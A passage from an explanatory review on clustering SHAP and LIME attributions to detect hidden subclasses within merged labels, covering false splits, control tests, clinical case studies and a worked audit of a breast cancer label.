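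The attributions changed gradually as the penalty weakened, but k-means still found two clusters of LIME attributions and between two and six clusters of SHAP attributions in each of the 100 divisions.

The same procedure found two clusters on average after Bensmail shuffled the tumour and normal labels. The models had learned nothing useful from the shuffled labels, since their accuracy was 90.6%, below the 93.1% they would have reached by always guessing "tumour". The number of clusters therefore could not distinguish real labels from shuffled ones, but the similarity of the attribution vectors could. With real labels, every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), compared with only 51% and 67% of pairs in the two control sets.

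Bensmail also created artificial data with one informative signal stored in two interchangeable columns. The procedure sorted 50 models into five clusters that differed only in the share of credit given to the first column: 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% or 5%. Because credit for the one signal could be split in any proportion, Bensmail warns against treating the number of clusters as the number of mechanisms.

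t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate gaps partly because both adjust what counts as "near" to how crowded each region is. The width of an empty strip in the plot is therefore a poor guide to the real distance, and a slight thinning of the data can become a visible gap. It is safer to measure the separation between clusters in the original attribution vectors.

### Steps in a tree's output

A decision tree turns a smooth trend into steps. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the probability of the merged label rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. A tree that splits at 35, 50 and 65 has four leaves, with outputs of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The average output is 0.5, so the only possible attributions for age are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375.

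Clustering these attributions gives four perfectly tight groups. A 34-year-old is grouped with a 21-year-old but not with a 36-year-old. The many small clusters for the single tree in the April 2026 simulation had the same cause. Averaging many trees with different cut-offs makes the steps smaller, but a small ensemble may still have large ones.

Testing on new people would not expose the problem, because they would fall into the same four leaves. Retraining on a different sample would probably move the cut-offs and change the groups of people near them. A neural network with a smooth output should give a continuous range of attributions instead. If the groups persist both after retraining and in the neural network, the leaves are unlikely to be the cause, although a real jump at a certain age, unrelated to subclasses, could also produce them.

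### Credit divided between similar features

If two features carry the same information, a model can use either one without losing accuracy. A tree can even use one feature for some examples and the other feature for the rest. Suppose that the merged class is x1 = 1, as in Layout 1, and that the data also contain an exact copy of x1 and a column of coin flips. A tree splits on the coin flip first. It then uses x1 if the flip is 0 and the copy if the flip is 1. It classifies every example correctly, and SHAP gives these attributions within the merged class:

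| Coin flip | x1 | Copy of x1 | Coin flip column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 |

The attributions form two equal clusters, which appear to contain examples that get their label for different reasons. Only the coin flip separates them, but its attribution is zero, so the attributions don't reveal the cause. New examples would show the same split. Retraining with a different random seed might remove the split or reverse the roles of the two columns, and in a large forest the differences between trees would mostly cancel out.

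Bensmail's gene models show that models with nearly the same accuracy can rank features very differently on real data. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly penalised models. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalised models, and in none for the weakly penalised models.

Researchers often try a range of penalties and average the resulting attributions. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this with two different ranges. The centres of the ranges differed by a factor of 1,000, but the models' mean accuracies differed by only 0.06 percentage points. After removing the genes that all the models shared, each researcher picked the top ten genes from each range for follow-up. On average, the two lists had 2.4 genes in common.

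Correlation between genes is a plausible cause. When Bensmail compressed the 1,000 genes into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components, the attributions formed a single cluster in every run. But compression also discards information and changes the features being explained, so Bensmail does not treat this result as proof.

Bensmail also clustered the models by their predicted probabilities and compared these clusters with the attribution clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index was 0.011 for LIME and 0.014 for SHAP, so someone who looked only at the predictions would not have found the attribution groups.

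The predictions formed only one cluster in 97 of the 100 divisions, and the index is always 0 when a single cluster is compared with several. These scores therefore do not mean that two clear groupings contradicted each other. If the scores are averages over all 100 divisions, the remaining three must have averaged about 0.37 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which is moderate agreement.

Changing the training examples can cause much more disagreement than changing the penalty. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation from the activity of 22,835 genes, and trained it on 20 different samples of 915 tumours. The table compares pairs of top-50 gene lists by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either.

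| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same model, different tumours | 0.887 |
| Different models, same tumours | 0.108 |
| Different models, different tumours | 0.099 |

The first two rows use 40 tumours per comparison, and the last uses each model's full test set. An overlap of 0.099 means two lists of 50 share about nine genes. Each model's attributions were consistent on new tumours but very different from those of another model trained in the same way. Stable attributions on new patients are therefore weak evidence that a retrained model would produce the same clusters.

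Averaging attributions over many models does not necessarily solve the problem. The averaged list of 50 genes shared only 23 with the list from the most similar single model. Clusters of averaged attributions could likewise describe a pattern that none of the models follows.

### Disagreement between model families

Accurate models from different families often rank features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four kinds of tree ensemble with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only examples for which all five models predicted the same class. The average rank correlation between SHAP attributions was 0.676 for pairs of tree ensembles, but 0.415 for pairs of a tree ensemble and logistic regression.

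In census data, for example, XGBoost relied most on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Of 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction, 99.5% had at least one difference between the models' top three features.

The gap may not be due entirely to the model family. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP, a sampling method that works with any model, for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two averages fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, but switching from two explanation methods to one could also have contributed.

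The paper also argues mathematically that the gap is unavoidable when features interact. It claims that, as the amount of data grows, two tree models that predict the same classes must converge to the same SHAP rankings, whereas a tree model and a linear model need not. The convergence proof has a serious flaw. It treats a model's output as a class, 0 or 1, but SHAP usually explains a score, and two models can predict the same classes while producing different scores.

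Layout 2 is a counterexample. Suppose one tree ensemble has log-odds of −2 + 8·x1 + 4·x2 and another has −2 + 4·x1 + 8·x2. Both classify all four cells correctly. In cell (1,1), the attributions are (4, 2) for the first model and (2, 4) for the second, so the features rank in opposite orders. The two models will predict the same class for every example we add from these cells, so adding examples does not guarantee that the rankings will match.

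If SHAP explained the predicted class instead, the proof would contradict the paper's claim that a gap must remain between a tree model and a linear model that predict the same classes. The proof's main step, from equal predictions to equal attributions, uses nothing specific to trees, so it would apply to these two models as well.

The experimental evidence for convergence is also weak. XGBoost models trained with different seeds always had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. But Thackshanaramana used the default settings, which do not randomly sample examples or features. As Bensmail notes, boosted trees are deterministic without such sampling, so the experiment probably compared each model with an identical copy. When Bensmail used random sampling, the average cosine similarity between the models' SHAP vectors was still 0.984. Changing the seed therefore made little difference on the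 tumour data, but this is only one result.

The measured disagreement still matters for clustering, even though the proof does not explain it. In another comparison by Thackshanaramana, the average correlation between attributions was 0.552 for two neural networks and 0.509 for a neural network and a tree ensemble. Retraining a neural network may therefore change its attributions almost as much as replacing it with a tree ensemble.

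A network's attributions can change while its predictions stay the same. A network with two outputs computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same quantity to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if the quantity depends on the features, it can change the attributions for either score. When Bensmail trained 100 networks with different seeds on each division of the tumour data, the SHAP attributions of two to seven networks formed a second cluster in 79 of the divisions. These networks' attributions pointed in roughly the opposite direction from the others', but their accuracy was almost the same. The LIME attributions, which explained the probabilities, formed only one cluster.

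### Bins and rare categories

The encoding of a feature can also create gaps. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel then kept the forest fixed, sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their bin. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Across these six versions, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45% to 94%, the SHAP attribution for age changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same.

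Patel counted a change as "large" if it exceeded 95% of the changes from rerunning SHAP on the original ages with a different seed. In the version where 45% of people had a large change, the median change was only 0.0009, or about a tenth of a percentage point of probability. In the version where 94% did, it was 0.0215, or about two percentage points. The order of the features hardly changed in any version, with median rank correlations of at least 0.979.

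The forest also received different inputs. Patel proves that using binned ages gives exactly the same SHAP values as moving the person's age and the background ages to their bin midpoints and then explaining the original forest. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP values depend on how the data represent age, not that they are unstable when the inputs stay the same.

Patel did not cluster the attributions, but binning could create a false split. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 gets an age of 29.2, and the next bin has a midpoint of about 53.5. The forest then receives ages about 24 years apart for two people aged 41 and 42, which could leave a gap between their attributions. LIME's standard program also sorts each continuous feature into four bins by default, so it could create similar gaps even when the model uses exact ages. Moving the bin edges is a simple check.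 If the clusters move with them, the binning probably created the split.

Features with many rare categories can produce large attributions from almost no information. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) studied 199 protein fragments from tumours, 129 of which trigger an immune response. The data record each fragment's source gene (173 genes in total) and its HLA type, the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment to the immune system.

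González compared 12 kinds of classifier. The source gene received 68.7% to 81.7% of all SHAP attribution in the five that learn a separate weight for each category, but at most 3.7% in the tree-based models. Removing the source gene and retraining reduced balanced accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.714 on average. Removing the HLA type as well reduced it to 0.629.

The best classifier was an exception. Its score fell from 0.760 to 0.713 without the source gene, but its scores varied between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the drop may be noise.

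González then shuffled the source genes among the fragments, retrained the models and recomputed SHAP, repeating this five times for each kind of classifier. In the models that had relied heavily on the source gene, the shuffled column received about the same share of the attribution as the real one. With 173 genes for 199 fragments, a model can base the weights of most genes on a single example each and so partly memorise the labels.

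In the best classifier, the source gene's attributions formed two groups far from zero, with few values in between. Someone might mistake this pattern for two kinds of fragment. Computing the attributions for held-out fragments should weaken the effect, because most of their genes would not be in the training data.

González calls this a "shuffled-label control", but it shuffles a feature, not the outcome labels. It tests whether that feature's attributions exceed what a meaningless column would receive. Bensmail's control shuffled the outcomes instead, which tests the whole procedure.

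### Control tests

No single test detects every kind of false split.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcome labels and retrain | the procedure finds equally strong clusters without a real label | false splits that appear only when a model learns something useful |
| Simulate a class with no subclasses | the clusters are cut from a smooth range | skewed or unusual data that the simulation does not reproduce |
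| Retrain with new seeds and samples | the split is an accident of one model | causes that every model shares, such as binned ages |
| Use another model family | the split comes from tree leaves or another feature of one family | problems in the data or encoding |
| Use held-out examples | the model memorised its training examples | steps and divisions of credit built into the model |
| Cluster the raw features | the attributions only repeat an obvious grouping | whether a new split comes from the data or the model |
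| Compare with forest proximities | the split depends on how SHAP divides credit | accidental splits in the forest |

For the test with shuffled outcomes, it is best to cluster the examples originally in the merged class, so that both runs cover the same examples. If the clusters are equally strong after shuffling, they are not evidence of what the classifier learned from the real label. The groups may still be real, because red and green apples differ in their pixels whatever their labels, and even a useless model may respond to that difference.

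We can simulate a class without subclasses by replacing the merged examples with artificial ones drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. We then retrain the model and repeat the whole analysis, including any choice of the number of clusters. If the real data have a higher silhouette score than each of 99 simulated datasets, the p-value is 1/100. However, a bell-shaped distribution does not reproduce long tails or yes/no features, so real data could get a low p-value without containing subclasses.

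Retraining is informative only if the new models really differ, and the XGBoost comparison shows that this requirement is easy to overlook. We can cluster the same examples by each model's attributions and compare the groups using AMI. High agreement makes it less likely that the groups are an accident of one model, but low agreement is harder to interpret because two accurate models can solve the same problem differently, as the two error-free trees for Layout 2 do.

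A false split can also reappear in held-out examples. If a class has a continuous range of attributions, k-means will cut it near the middle in both training and test data.

Forest proximities should come from a separately trained forest. In the coin-flip case, examples with different flips never share a leaf, so proximities from that tree would show the same false split as its attributions. The two methods would then agree only because both used the same tree.

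## What a detected split says about the meaning of a label

Suppose the attributions for a merged class form two clusters that persist through retraining and the other control tests. At least four explanations are still possible, and each has different consequences for the label.

When a class splits, its label may cover two kinds of thing. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, used gene activity to predict the subtypes of 278 breast tumours, then compared the subtypes with the results of chemotherapy given before surgery. After chemotherapy, no cancer remained in 15 of the 28 patients with predicted "HER2-enriched" tumours, compared with 6 of the 100 with predicted "Luminal A" tumours. The label "breast cancer" covers both subtypes, although the difference between them matters for treatment.

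The class may instead contain one kind of thing with two appearances. A train looks different from the front and from the side, and a disease can look different in its early and late stages. Measuring the same patients repeatedly would help distinguish stages of one disease from two separate diseases, because patients would move from one cluster to the other as the disease progressed.

The split may also come from how people collected the data, as with the source tag on the horse photographs. *Applying machine learning methods to identify genetically distinct patient subgroups in COVID-19* describes symptom clusters among critically ill patients. One group, whose symptoms were mostly unrecorded, appeared consistently, and the researchers validated their clusters on a larger dataset of 51,068 people. But if hospitals tend to leave the same forms blank, this group will reappear in any dataset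 they collect the same way.

Finally, the model or the clustering method may have produced the split, as in the tree that used a coin flip to choose between two copies of a feature. Green et al. (2024), in *Multi-method phenotyping of Long COVID patients using high-dimensional symptom data*, found that clusters based on 162 symptoms depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. Each algorithm gave internally consistent groups that the others did not reproduce, and the patients' symptoms varied smoothly.

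| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds under one name | a treatment helps one group but not the other | patients move between the groups over time |
| One kind with two appearances | the same patient or object appears in both groups at different times or from different angles | the groups have different causes or need different treatments |
| Data collection | the groups follow the hospital, machine or date | the groups reappear within each hospital |
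| Model or clustering method | the groups change with a new model or algorithm | several kinds of model and algorithm find the same groups |

A difference in later outcomes is weaker evidence that a label covers two distinct kinds than it may seem. Suppose that the risk of death rises steadily from 0% to 40% with the severity of a single disease, and that patients are spread evenly over that range. Cutting the range in half gives one group with 10% mortality and another with 30%, and a second hospital would find the same gap. Comparing patients just above and just below the cut is a better test, because in this example both would have a risk of about 20%.

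This matters for studies with otherwise strong validation. *Machine learning of COVID-19 clinical data identifies population structures with therapeutic potential* describes 29 clusters among 6,099 hospital patients, based on raw clinical data. Mortality differed markedly between the clusters, which also predicted it in two further cohorts of 996 and 1,011 patients. The clusters are clearly informative about prognosis, but 29 groups made by dividing up a few continuous scales could be informative too.

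Randomised trials can provide stronger evidence. If a treatment lowered mortality from 40% to 30% in one cluster and raised it from 40% to 50% in another of equal size, the trial would show no overall effect, but analysing the clusters separately would reveal the difference. *Supervised Clustering of Critically Ill Patients* describes a project motivated by this possibility. Cohort studies had reported that plasma from recovered patients helped people with COVID-19, randomised trials had not confirmed the benefit, and the patients' immune responses varied widely.

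### Ranking differences by their bearing on the label

The main argument for clustering attributions is that raw data contain many differences unrelated to the label. Oropeza-Valdez, Padron-Manrique and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring metabolic anomalies in COVID-19 and post-COVID-19*, compared patients by the levels of substances in their blood. Glucose and lactic acid dominated the clustering of the raw data because their values were much larger than those of the other substances. Putting all the substances on the same scale removes this problem, but gives a substance with no connection to the disease as much weight as one that is central to it.

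*Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (Zheng, Allam and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on 3,000 artificial patients with 30 features. Ten features determined which of four subtypes a patient belonged to, and the other 20 were noise. On average, the noise accounts for two thirds of the squared distance between two random patients, so the raw data showed no clear subtypes. The researchers then merged three of the subtypes under a "disease" label, trained a classifier and clustered its SHAP values. Almost 100% of the patients in each cluster had the same subtype.

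However, this test suits the method. Each subtype within the disease class had two features of its own, so the classifier had to use different features for each. This is closer to Layout 2 than to Layout 1 or 3. About a fifth of the patients who fit the rule for one subtype also fit the rule for another, so the score depends partly on how the researchers assigned these patients.

When a real classifier uses different evidence to assign the same label to different groups of examples, it is reasonable to check whether the groups have different causes. Clustering the raw data gives no such reason to investigate one difference over another.

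### Dependence on the alternatives

The main argument against reading a split as a fact about the label is that attributions depend on which other classes the model had to rule out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur texture may help the model separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why it classifies the picture as a dog and not a cat.

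Changing the alternatives can therefore change the split, even if the merged class stays the same. Take the merged cells of Layout 3, with A at (1,0) and B at (0,1), and let the "other" class contain only (0,0). A tree trained on these three equally common cells gives the merged label to any example with at least one feature equal to 1. Using the same three cells as the background, the attributions are:

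| "Other" class | Vector for A | Vector for B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) only | (1/2, −1/6) | (−1/6, 1/2) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Adding examples of (1,1) to the "other" class removes the split, although nothing about A or B has changed.

Oropeza-Valdez and colleagues' results show a similar change in real data. Three clusters consisted mainly of post-COVID patients when the classifier compared them with healthy controls, and four did when it compared them with people who had acute COVID-19. Glucose was among the most important features in the first comparison, and alpha-ketoglutaric acid was in the second. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers trained a new model and clustered its attributions afresh for each comparison.

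This dependence on the alternative classes can be useful. If doctors need to distinguish a disease from three similar ones, a classifier trained to do that gives more relevant attributions than one trained to distinguish the disease from good health. But a claim about the disease itself needs more support. A split that appears with several different sets of alternatives is less likely to be an accident of one comparison.

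A missing split is even harder to interpret. According to Liu and colleagues, Luminal A and Luminal B tumours both have oestrogen receptors and differ mainly in how fast their cells divide. As in Layout 1, a classifier could recognise a merged "luminal" class by the shared receptors alone and show no split. Confusing the two subtypes can still affect whether a patient gets chemotherapy.

### Clinical studies without known subclasses

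Schulz and colleagues could check their cancer clusters against known immune subtypes. When nobody knows the true subclasses, researchers need other evidence, such as later outcomes, a second group of patients or differences in response to treatment.

In an early clinical example, *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021) used self-reported symptoms from people with COVID-19. According to Zheng and colleagues, Cooper's team trained XGBoost, computed SHAP values, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. The classifier predicted infection status, according to *Supervised clustering for better cluster analysis*, a summary of Cooper's approach. Among 2,479 people who had tested positive, the method found 16 "symptom presentations" that simple rules could tell apart.

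The attributions show which symptoms helped the classifier recognise an infection. A symptom that is just as common in uninfected people could get a small attribution, even if it matters greatly to patients. The 16 clusters are also weak evidence of 16 kinds of illness, since four yes/no symptoms can combine in 16 ways. Cooper and colleagues left the comparison of the clusters with later outcomes to future work.

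Clustering symptoms without attributions has had more outside validation. *Distinct clinical symptom patterns in patients hospitalised* reports four groups that each differed in symptoms and mortality from patients with the core symptoms of COVID-19. One group had confusion and another had few symptoms. The researchers replicated the groups within their own study and found similar patterns in people with mild disease. They still considered clinical judgement necessary to decide which differences were useful.

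The post-COVID study was much smaller. Oropeza-Valdez and colleagues used measurements of 111 blood substances from 142 people with acute COVID-19, 48 post-COVID patients and 38 controls. Their XGBoost model for distinguishing all three groups was 97.8% accurate on test data, which amounts to one mistake among only about 46 people. Its average accuracy in cross-validation was 90.7%.

The researchers trained a separate model for each pair of groups, applied UMAP to the SHAP values, and clustered the result with HDBSCAN. This gave eight clusters for controls and acute cases, five for controls and post-COVID patients, and nine for acute and post-COVID cases. Dividing 48 patients among three clusters leaves an average of at most 16 per cluster, or 12 with four clusters.

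The three post-COVID clusters in the comparison with controls did not differ in number of symptoms. The researchers suggest that these clusters may be subtypes of the condition, but did not test them on a second cohort or compare them with later outcomes or responses to treatment. They also acknowledge that they could not account for diet, medication or other illnesses.

Data collection may also have had an influence, because the samples came from two earlier studies and the researchers did not rescale the measurements. A difference between the studies could have made post-COVID patients easier to recognise. A difference that affected all 48 patients equally would not explain a split among them, but differences in handling within one study could.

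Zheng and colleagues had much more data for their study of postoperative delirium, a state of confusion that can follow surgery. They used hospital records of 3,118 intensive-care patients aged 65 or over, with 587 features from before, during and after the operation. Gradient boosting gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.743. They then applied hierarchical clustering to the SHAP values and chose four clusters based on a numerical measure and physicians' advice.

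They describe three of these clusters as possible kinds of delirium. One was associated with a low count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) and with use of the sedative dexmedetomidine. In another, breathing rate and blood pressure were especially important. Almost everyone in the third had dementia.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the dementia cluster strongly supports their approach, because dementia is a well-known risk factor for delirium. The cluster does suggest that the model learned something medically sensible. But dementia was already a feature in the data, so anyone could have found the patients who have it by sorting on one column. It is also unclear whether these patients have a different kind of delirium or are more vulnerable to the same kind. Doctors decide who gets the sedative, so a cluster based on its use could partly reflect their decisions.

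The clusters were fairly stable. Zheng and colleagues compared them with those from nine other models, trained with different seeds and divisions of the data, and found a median overlap above 88%. This figure is not corrected for chance. Random assignment would give about 25% with four equal clusters, but 73% if one cluster held 85% of the patients and the others 5% each. All the patients came from one hospital.

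| Study | Groups | Clusters | Outside validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 2,479 people with COVID-19 | 16 | comparison with outcomes left to future work |
| Oropeza-Valdez and colleagues | 142 acute cases, 48 post-COVID patients, 38 controls | 8, 5 and 9 in the three comparisons | no second cohort, later outcomes or treatment response |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3,118 intensive-care patients | 4 | no second cohort, later outcomes or treatment response |

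### Cohorts with different label sets

Testing a split on a second cohort requires the labels to mean the same thing in both. The label sets differed in a study by Liu and colleagues, who trained a logistic regression model on tumours from METABRIC, a breast cancer collection with six subtype labels, and tested it on 987 tumours from another collection, TCGA. The TCGA labels follow the PAM50 standard, which has only five subtypes and does not include METABRIC's "claudin-low".

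The model was 73.76% accurate on TCGA. Of its about 259 errors, 75 were tumours it labelled claudin-low, a label that no TCGA tumour had. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the five allowed labels without retraining it, about 59 of those 75 tumours received the correct label, and accuracy rose to 79.74%.

Claudin-low tumours cannot simply go back into one broader class. In a subset of 694 TCGA patients, the restricted model reassigned 64 predicted claudin-low tumours across all five remaining subtypes: 34 basal-like, 19 Luminal A, 7 normal-like, 3 HER2-enriched and 1 Luminal B.

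The better way to convert the data to five labels for retraining depended on the cohort. On TCGA, leaving claudin-low tumours out of the training data gave 80.04% accuracy, and relabelling them as basal-like gave 76.90%. In a smaller cohort with more basal-like tumours, relabelling gave 72.18% and leaving them out gave 69.55%.

Merging labels can cause larger errors than removing a class. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues labelled the second cohort's Luminal B tumours as Luminal A. The original model seemed to be 79.43% accurate, but it would have scored 12.0 points higher if restricted to the labels used in that cohort. Many of its apparent mistakes were correct under the more detailed labels. When claudin-low tumours were removed from the cohort instead, the loss was only 1.74 points.

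Liu and colleagues also tried to work out from the predictions alone which labels a cohort used. One standard method estimated that 7.5% of the TCGA tumours were claudin-low, although none had that label. They therefore recommend taking the allowed labels from the cohort's documentation. Attributions likewise can suggest groups within a class but cannot show which groups the label's creators meant to include.

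### An audit of the label "luminal"

Suppose a hospital records Luminal A and Luminal B tumours under the single label "luminal", and a research team wants to know whether to split the label. The tumour counts and expert judgements in this example are invented.

The team starts by writing down what it expects to see if the label merges the two subtypes. Genes linked to cell division should be more active in one cluster, and patients in that cluster should respond to chemotherapy more often. The team also lists other possible causes of the clusters, such as differences between the two laboratories that process the samples, and decides in advance what evidence would justify splitting the label.

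Next, the team trains a classifier on the existing labels, which are luminal, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. It computes attributions on held-out tumours for all four class scores, because the luminal score alone could hide the split. It also repeats the calculation with each of the other classes as the only background.

The team clusters the attributions of 1,000 luminal tumours, including those the classifier got wrong. This gives groups of 620 and 380, which pass the control tests.

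In the raw features, genes linked to cell division are more active in the smaller group, as expected. But one laboratory processed 70% of that group and only 40% of the larger one, so the team repeats the clustering separately for each laboratory. Both times, two groups appear with the same difference in gene activity. The laboratories may affect the size of the groups, but they are unlikely to be the only cause of the split.

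Two pathologists then examine 100 random tumours from each group without knowing which group each tumour came from. They classify 12 tumours from the larger group and 70 from the smaller one as Luminal B. Because the groups differ in size, the team has to weight these results:

estimated share of Luminal B = 0.62 × 0.12 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.34

A simple average of the two samples would be 41%. With the same weights, the clusters match the pathologists' labels for about 81% of the tumours. The clusters could hardly do much better if the pathologists agree with each other on only 85%, but they are a rather inaccurate version of the distinction if the pathologists agree on 98%.

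The pathologists label several hundred more tumours, and the team retrains the classifier with separate labels for Luminal A and Luminal B. The team uses the pathologists' labels rather than the clusters because the clusters came from the same genes, so a model could easily learn to reproduce them. The team then measures how well the new model separates the subtypes in tumours left out of training. Accuracy on the broad label may hardly improve, as in the full CIFAR-100 comparison, but this would not be a reason to reject the split.

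The team also needs evidence about treatment. In Liu and colleagues' data, no cancer remained after chemotherapy in 9 of 68 patients with predicted Luminal B tumours and 6 of 100 with predicted Luminal A. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 260 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold.

The team can now choose between three options:

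- Split the label if experts can apply the distinction reliably, the groups reappear in another hospital, and the difference affects treatment.
- Keep the label if the groups are stages of one disease or come from data collection, and record the stage or laboratory separately.
- Redefine the labels if the groups cut across existing classes, as the predicted claudin-low tumours did.

In this example, the team would have good reason to split the label even before a larger treatment study. PAM50 already separates Luminal A from Luminal B, the pathologists can recognise both, and the distinction can affect treatment decisions. The hospital should keep a rule for converting both new labels back to "luminal" so it can compare new results with older records.
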